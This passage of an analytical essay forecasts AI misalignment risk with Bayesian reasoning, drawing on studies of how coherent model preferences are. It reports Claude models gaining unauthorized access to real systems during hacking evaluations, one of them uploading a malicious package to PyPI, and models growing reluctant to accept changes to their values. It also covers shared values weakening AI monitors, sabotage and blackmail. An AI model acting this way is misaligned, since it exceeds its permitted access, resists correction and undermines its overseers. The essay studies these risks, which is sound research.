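| Preference for non-coercive power | No trend; moderately positive throughout |
| Acceptance of changes to its own values | Falls |
| Similarity between models' utilities | Rises |

Anyone could get a reassuring or an alarming headline from this table by picking one row. All four trends come from the same models and largely the same outcomes, so a forecaster who takes one seriously should take the others seriously too.

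The fall in preference for coercive power is good news, but it addresses only part of the danger. A system that acts through software would mostly gain money, access or influence, none of which requires physical force. Non-coercive power is more relevant to such a system, and the models' moderate preference for it doesn't fade as they become more capable.

The trend in accepting value change can be read more innocently than as confirmation of Omohundro's prediction. In the most severe reversals, a future model prefers something terrible to something good, such as an asteroid strike to a kayak. A sensible model should rate that future low, and its developers would agree. To measure resistance to correction, researchers would need to test reversals that the developers want, such as a model coming to value American and Japanese lives equally. Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show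 current models actively resisting changes to their values.

Reluctance to change also protects whatever a model already values, good or bad. If a model strongly dislikes coercion, this reluctance could make it harder for a malicious user to train that dislike away. In GPT-4o, the same reluctance could protect the model's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives.

A drop in noise could produce some of these slopes, because it strengthens correlations even if the models' values stay the same. Stronger models could look more attached to their values when they have only become more consistent.

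The flat row, preference for non-coercive power, tests this explanation. This preference is measured as a positive correlation, so less noise should have raised it. It didn't rise, so either noise had little effect or stronger models actually prefer non-coercive power less than weaker models do.

### Shared values and correlated failures

Mazeika and colleagues measured how alike the models are by comparing the utilities of every pair. They also grouped models with similar MMLU scores and calculated how much the utilities for each outcome varied within each group. The variation shrinks as scores rise, and this pattern holds across different classes of models.

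This matters for a forecast because systems that share values may also fail together. Suppose ten systems each have a 10 percent chance of holding some dangerous value. The next table compares the case where their values are independent with the case where they are identical.

| Event | Independent values | Identical values |
|---|---|---|
| At least one system has the dangerous value | 65% | 10% |
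| At least six have it | 0.015% | 10% |
| All ten have it | 0.00000001% | 10% |

Convergence makes the world safer if one dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe, because there are fewer separate chances for something to go wrong. It makes the world more dangerous if other systems could otherwise contain the dangerous one, because they probably share its fault. For the same reason, a model that developers use to monitor another may fail to flag harmful behavior if the two share the same values.

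The observed convergence doesn't show how close real systems are to the right-hand column. Most of the 500 outcomes are uncontroversial, and two models could agree about asteroids and poverty but disagree about whether AIs should own property. Two models' utilities will also look more alike as their answers become less noisy, even if neither model's values change. A forecaster would do better to look at agreement on the few outcomes where a shared mistake could be disastrous.

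### Trust, resistance and accidents

*Incoherent Values?* presents coherence as desirable. The researchers argue that people can trust an autonomous agent only if its values are both reasonable and coherent. If an agent's choice in one situation reveals nothing about its choice in a similar one, nobody can predict how it will behave outside its training conditions. They also suggest using their ladders as a training signal to make agents more coherent.

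Mazeika and colleagues worry that models may develop coherent values that nobody chose and become less willing to give them up. Their proposed remedy, having developers rewrite a model's utilities directly, also depends on coherence, because a model without stable utilities leaves little to rewrite. Hägele and colleagues, who studied scattered errors, treat inconsistency itself as a source of accidents.

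These views are easier to compare with some simple arithmetic. Let b be the probability that a powerful system's values are bad, P the probability that a coherent system with bad values causes a catastrophe, and A the probability that an incoherent system causes one by accident. If a coherent system with acceptable values is safe, then coherence increases the danger when

bP > A, or b > A/P.

If P is 40 percent and A is 2 percent, both invented for this example, the threshold for b is 5 percent. If b is 10 percent, the coherent system has a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, twice the incoherent system's chance. If b is 1 percent, the coherent system's chance is 0.4 percent, a fifth of the incoherent system's.

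On this view, the three groups could agree about coherence itself. Mazeika and colleagues have reason to think b is high because they found values that developers didn't intend. Hägele and colleagues emphasize A. The trust argument in *Incoherent Values?* holds only for systems with reasonable values, so training agents to be more coherent would reduce risk when b is below the threshold and increase it when b is above.

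The calculation treats coherence as all or nothing, but a system with consistent preferences could still act erratically on long tasks, so it could cause harm either by pursuing bad values or by accident. A more capable system could do more damage in pursuit of bad values, which raises P. It may also make fewer mistakes, which lowers A, unless people respond by giving it more responsibility. If P rises and A falls, the threshold drops, and a probability of bad values that was tolerable in a weaker system becomes too high in a stronger one.

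## Turning the trend into a changed forecast

Forecasters can only estimate the probability that a stronger system will have bad values, and they then have to decide how far the coherence trend should change their estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls Bayesian methods the natural framework for AI risk. With these methods, an expert states a probability and revises it in light of new results, such as a model evaluation. The probabilities in the following calculations are illustrative, but using them requires a forecaster to take a position on what else could have produced the trend.

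### A hypothesis that could turn out false

A forecast needs a more specific hypothesis than "AI will become dangerous." A usable one, H, is that the first systems to score 187 on the Epoch Capabilities Index will have stable goals that their developers did not intend and will pursue them across situations. A score of 187 is 20 points above GPT-6 Astra's, and that gap is about half the one between GPT-4o and Astra. Since a revision of the index could shift every score, H should refer to the September 2026 version.

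H's wording excludes some things people might otherwise count. Models already have stable preferences that nobody seems to have wanted. For example, Wang and colleagues found that all 20 of their models avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would dislike. On their pooled estimate, models choose an otherwise similar question instead about six times in seven. H doesn't count this behavior, because a model that avoids awkward questions when someone offers it an alternative isn't yet pursuing a goal. H also excludes a model that cheats on only one kind of programming test, and a model that consistently does what its developers wanted.

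A forecaster also needs a way to check afterwards whether H was true. H could count as true if outside investigators with full access to a system's logs find that it took unrequested steps towards the same goal in at least three unrelated kinds of work. This covers only part of the danger, since accidents and deliberate misuse need separate forecasts.

The evidence, E, is that coherence rose with capability among the models that researchers had tested by the summer of 2026.

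### What the trend is worth

Bayes' rule in odds form is

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A forecaster who starts by giving H a 10 percent chance has odds of 1 to 9. Suppose she gives the trend a 95 percent chance if H is true, because models developing stable goals should make increasingly consistent choices. The other 5 percent covers the possibility that such goals appear suddenly or that the questionnaires miss them. Her new forecast depends on how likely the trend would be if H is false.

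| P(E if H is false) | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.17 | 26% |
| 70% | 1.36 | 13% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% |

In the middle row, 1/9 × 1.36 is 0.151, and converting these odds back into a probability gives 0.151/1.151, or 13 percent.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on how generative AI produces convincing but false scientific results, explains why the denominator usually affects the result more than the numerator. The numerator can't exceed 100 percent and is often close to that already. Here, raising the numerator from 95 to 100 percent would lift the middle forecast only from 13.1 to 13.7 percent, while lowering the denominator from 70 to 30 percent would double it.

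The denominator should therefore account for anything that could produce the trend without H. One way to estimate it is to list the ways H could be false, give each a weight, and ask how likely the trend would be in each case.

| If H is false because later systems will have... | Weight | Chance of the trend | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| stable goals that their developers intended | 30% | 95% | 28.5% |
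| no stable goals, but today's stronger models understand the questions better and show less position bias | 40% | 85% | 34% |
| no stable goals, and today's stronger models have no such advantage | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 70% |

The comprehension confound affects the second row. If a forecaster overlooked it and gave that row a 25 percent chance too, the total would fall to 46 percent and her forecast would rise to 19 percent instead of 13. Having few independent models also raises the chances in the table, since a handful of models can show a trend by luck.

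A denominator of 30 percent is hard to defend with these weights. Systems with intended goals alone contribute 28.5 points, which leaves almost nothing for better comprehension or chance. Someone who uses 30 percent is in effect assuming that coherence seldom rises unless bad goals are developing.

Forecasters will still disagree mainly because their starting probabilities differ. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report, which found that some experts consider a loss of control within several years implausible and others consider it likely. A likelihood ratio of 1.36 raises a starting probability of 1 percent to 1.4 percent, and one of 50 percent to 58 percent.

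### Counting one result four times

Mazeika and colleagues report that decisiveness, cycle probability, held-out accuracy and the utility maximization score all improve with capability. Suppose each result has a likelihood ratio of 1.36. Multiplying the four gives 3.4, which would raise a forecast from 10 percent to 27 percent. Multiplying would be right if the results were independent, but they come from overlapping sets of models, and a drop in noise would improve all four at once.

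The correct rule uses the probability of each new result given the results already counted. Once decisiveness has risen, the other three measures will probably improve whether or not H is true. If each has a 97 percent chance of improving when H is true and 95 percent when it is false, each multiplies the likelihood ratio by only 1.02. The combined ratio is then 1.44, and the forecast is 13.8 percent, less than a percentage point above the forecast from decisiveness alone.

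Automated forecasters face the same problem. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a language model estimates the likelihoods as news comes in. The paper notes that an exact update would have to account for the full history or an adequate summary of it, and that its method can't guarantee this.

### Counting what the prior already includes

A forecaster may have expected coherence to rise before anyone measured it. With a denominator of 70 percent and a prior of 10 percent, she gives a rise a 72.5 percent chance. Her prior is then the weighted average of two forecasts: 13.1 percent if coherence rises and 1.8 percent if it doesn't. Once she sees the rise, she should move to 13.1 percent. This small increase balances the larger but less likely decrease she would have had to make if the curves had been flat.

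Someone who read the 2025 paper before settling on 10 percent has already accounted for rising coherence, so the trend shouldn't change their forecast. Many people forecasting now will be in this position. A forecaster who has already moved from 10 to 13 percent because of the trend and then applies the ratio of 1.36 again will reach 17 percent without having learned anything new.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that the order of the evidence doesn't matter to an ideal Bayesian reasoner. But each piece should count only once. This applies to replications too, since anyone who believed the 2025 curves should have expected Wang and colleagues to find something similar. If she gave their result a 95 percent chance when H is true and an 85 percent chance when H is false, her probability for H rises from 13.1 to 14.4 percent.

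### Assuming that the curve will continue

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 15 percent if coherence keeps rising until systems score 187, and at 8 percent if it doesn't. If she thinks both are equally likely, her forecast is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 8 = 11.5 percent. If new data make her 70 percent confident that the rise will continue, her forecast becomes 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 8 = 12.9 percent. If she instead treats the rise as certain to continue, her forecast becomes 15 percent, an increase two and a half times as large as the data justify. Certainty is especially hard to justify when the measures are near their ceiling.

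Research on evaluation awareness shows how such an extrapolation can fail. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to tell from a model's activations whether it was processing a test or ordinary use. Across 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, the signal grew with size as a power law, meaning that each doubling in size multiplied it by the same factor. The paper claimed that this would allow forecasts of deceptive behaviour in larger models.

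A later study, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), compared models of different sizes within each family and found no such law. On its scale, 0.5 means a probe does no better than chance. Google's Gemma 2 models scored 0.756 at 2 billion parameters, 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models reached 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and then partly recovered. Extrapolating from the smallest Gemma 2 model with the power law would have predicted a rise in scores, but they fell.

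Developers also extrapolate from reassuring trends. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 bases its prior expectations partly on experience with earlier models. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), much of the company's confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 came from the model's similarity to predecessors that people had used widely without signs of intentional misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 again argues from earlier models, but lists as a limitation that propensities might change suddenly with scale. Forecasters who want more evidence before extending the coherence trend to stronger models should also want it before extending a record of good behaviour.

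*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) gives some evidence that forecasts about stronger models can work. Its method predicts whether fine-tuning on a particular dataset will make a model misbehave in a particular way. An AI auditor reads the dataset and rates how consistently it pushes towards that failure and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour in general. A statistical model combines these ratings with how often weaker models developed the failure and how often the target model already showed it before fine-tuning. On the five most capable models, which the researchers had held out, the forecasts were significantly better than chance. But the method requires the training data and the target model, and someone extending the coherence curve to a score of 187 has neither.

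### Unsanctioned actions during tests

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the assessment for the evaluation organization METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from the report itself, so their review is a check on Anthropic's reasoning and shouldn't count as a second set of observations.

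Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. All four happened in hacking evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence in its environment that it was not. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make this evidence clearer, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

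The rate of such behaviour depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic found three of the incidents among roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or one per 47,000. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, or one per 120 million. The first rate is closer to what a forecaster needs, because a model can't break into a real company without internet access.

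These incidents are direct evidence that an AI system can do real harm, but weaker evidence for H. The models were carrying out an attack that somebody had assigned, and a system with no goal of its own could do the same by trying too hard at its task. If incidents like these were 60 percent likely with H true and 40 percent likely with H false, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and a forecaster who had reached 13 percent because of the trend would move to 18 percent.

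The incidents don't confirm the trend. They all involve one developer's models, and nobody compared the outcomes with those models' stated preferences. An agent with erratic preferences could also have uploaded the package. To connect the two kinds of evidence, researchers would have to show that an unsanctioned action served something the model consistently ranks highly. The two kinds of evidence still aren't fully independent, because more capable models both answer more consistently and hack better. The 60 and 40 percent should therefore be estimates for models already known to be coherent.

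Experiments with simulated work add to the direct evidence. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers. These behaviours are troubling, but they don't obviously serve a common end. Helping a fraudster and helping someone expose wrongdoing even seem to serve opposite ends. So a forecaster should be more hesitant to treat them as evidence for H than as evidence of a general risk of harm.

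### An optimist, a sceptic and an undecided reader

Three reasonable people could put quite different numbers into the same formula. In this table, they all assume that if H is true, the trend has a 95 percent chance and the incidents have a 60 percent chance.

| Reader | Prior | Chance of the trend if H is false | After the trend | Chance of the incidents if H is false | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
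| Optimist | 4% | 95% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Sceptic | 5% | 90% | 5.3% | 50% | 6.3% |
| Undecided | 10% | 70% | 13% | 40% | 18% |

The optimist expects future systems to have stable goals and developers to get those goals right. She can point to *Alignment is not solved* (2026), a post by the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike. He describes audits in which one AI agent tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third model judges the result. By this measure, Claude models became much better aligned over six months of 2025, and a group of failures that included blackmail fell to essentially zero. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise describes alignment as improving along with capability.

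Neither source would support a prior near zero. Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what today's models produce. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* warns that alignment isn't improving fast enough to match the higher stakes. The new failures that Lynch and colleagues found suggest that a developer can train away the misbehaviour it knows about while other kinds remain.

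The sceptic doubts that the models have goals at all. He thinks the curves mostly show better comprehension, and he notes that models don't work harder for prizes they rank higher when asked. He can also cite Chawla and colleagues, whose results suggest that a model may switch between several rankings. If so, it may have no single goal to pursue.

The trend changes the optimist's and the sceptic's forecasts very little. She accepts that the coherence is real but thinks it harmless, while he doubts that it is coherence of preferences. A test that ruled out comprehension as the explanation would therefore change his mind more than hers. The incidents change her forecast more than his. Her low prior depended on training working, so unsanctioned hacking is strong evidence against that prior, and her forecast for H ends up higher than his. He treats the incidents as accidents, so his forecast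 for H barely changes, though his separate forecast for accidents should rise.

The trend matters much only for undecided readers, and even they learn more from four incidents than from all the curves together.

### Results that would change the forecast

Before anyone runs a test, a forecaster can work out how much its result is likely to move her. If her current probability is p, and the result has probability a with H true and b with H false, the average size of the move is

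2p(1 − p) × |a − b|.

The undecided reader's forecast is now 18 percent. The next table applies the formula to five possible results, each of which would raise her forecast if researchers found it and lower it if they looked properly and didn't find it.

| Result | Chance if H is true | Chance if H is false | Forecast if found | Forecast if not found | Average move (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
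| Agents' unsanctioned actions serve the same end in unrelated tasks | 60% | 10% | 58% | 9% | 15 |
| Stated preferences predict costly actions better in stronger models | 80% | 40% | 31% | 7% | 12 |
| Stronger models resist changes to their values that developers want | 70% | 30% | 35% | 9% | 12 |
| Coherence about outcomes rises faster than consistency on reading questions | 70% | 45% | 26% | 11% | 8 |
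| The next flagship models have fewer preference cycles | 60% | 55% | 20% | 17% | 1.5 |

The last result is the cheapest to get and the least useful, because cycle probability is already close to its floor in strong models.

Developers are best placed to look for a common purpose because they hold the transcripts. Anthropic has searched hundreds of millions of them for signs of internet access. Developers could use a similar search to collect every unrequested action by one model, then ask independent judges, who don't know which actions came from the same model, whether they can sort the actions by purpose. If the judges found the same purpose in coding, research and office work, the undecided reader should think H more likely than not.

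Abels and colleagues have a useful design for testing how stated preferences relate to action. They compared questionnaire-based predictions with results only in the final round of each game, when a player has no later moves to plan for, so short-sightedness can't explain a mismatch. The most consistent mismatch was in the players' own payoffs. Researchers could repeat the test without assigned personas, on models of very different strength, to see whether the mismatch shrinks as capability rises.

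For the comparison with reading questions, strict monotonicity weighted by the size of each drop would suit both kinds of question, because it leaves more room for models' scores to improve than cycle counts do.

Forecasters can test whether coherence predicts bad behaviour before any system scores 187. *Alignment Forecasting* already tests predictions on held-out stronger models. Researchers could add each model's preference coherence, measured before fine-tuning, to the information from the training data and weaker models, and see whether the predictions improve. If they do, P(E if H is false) is probably lower than 70 percent and the trend deserves more weight. If they don't, a forecaster should move that probability towards 90 percent, where the trend raises a 10 percent forecast by only half a percentage point.
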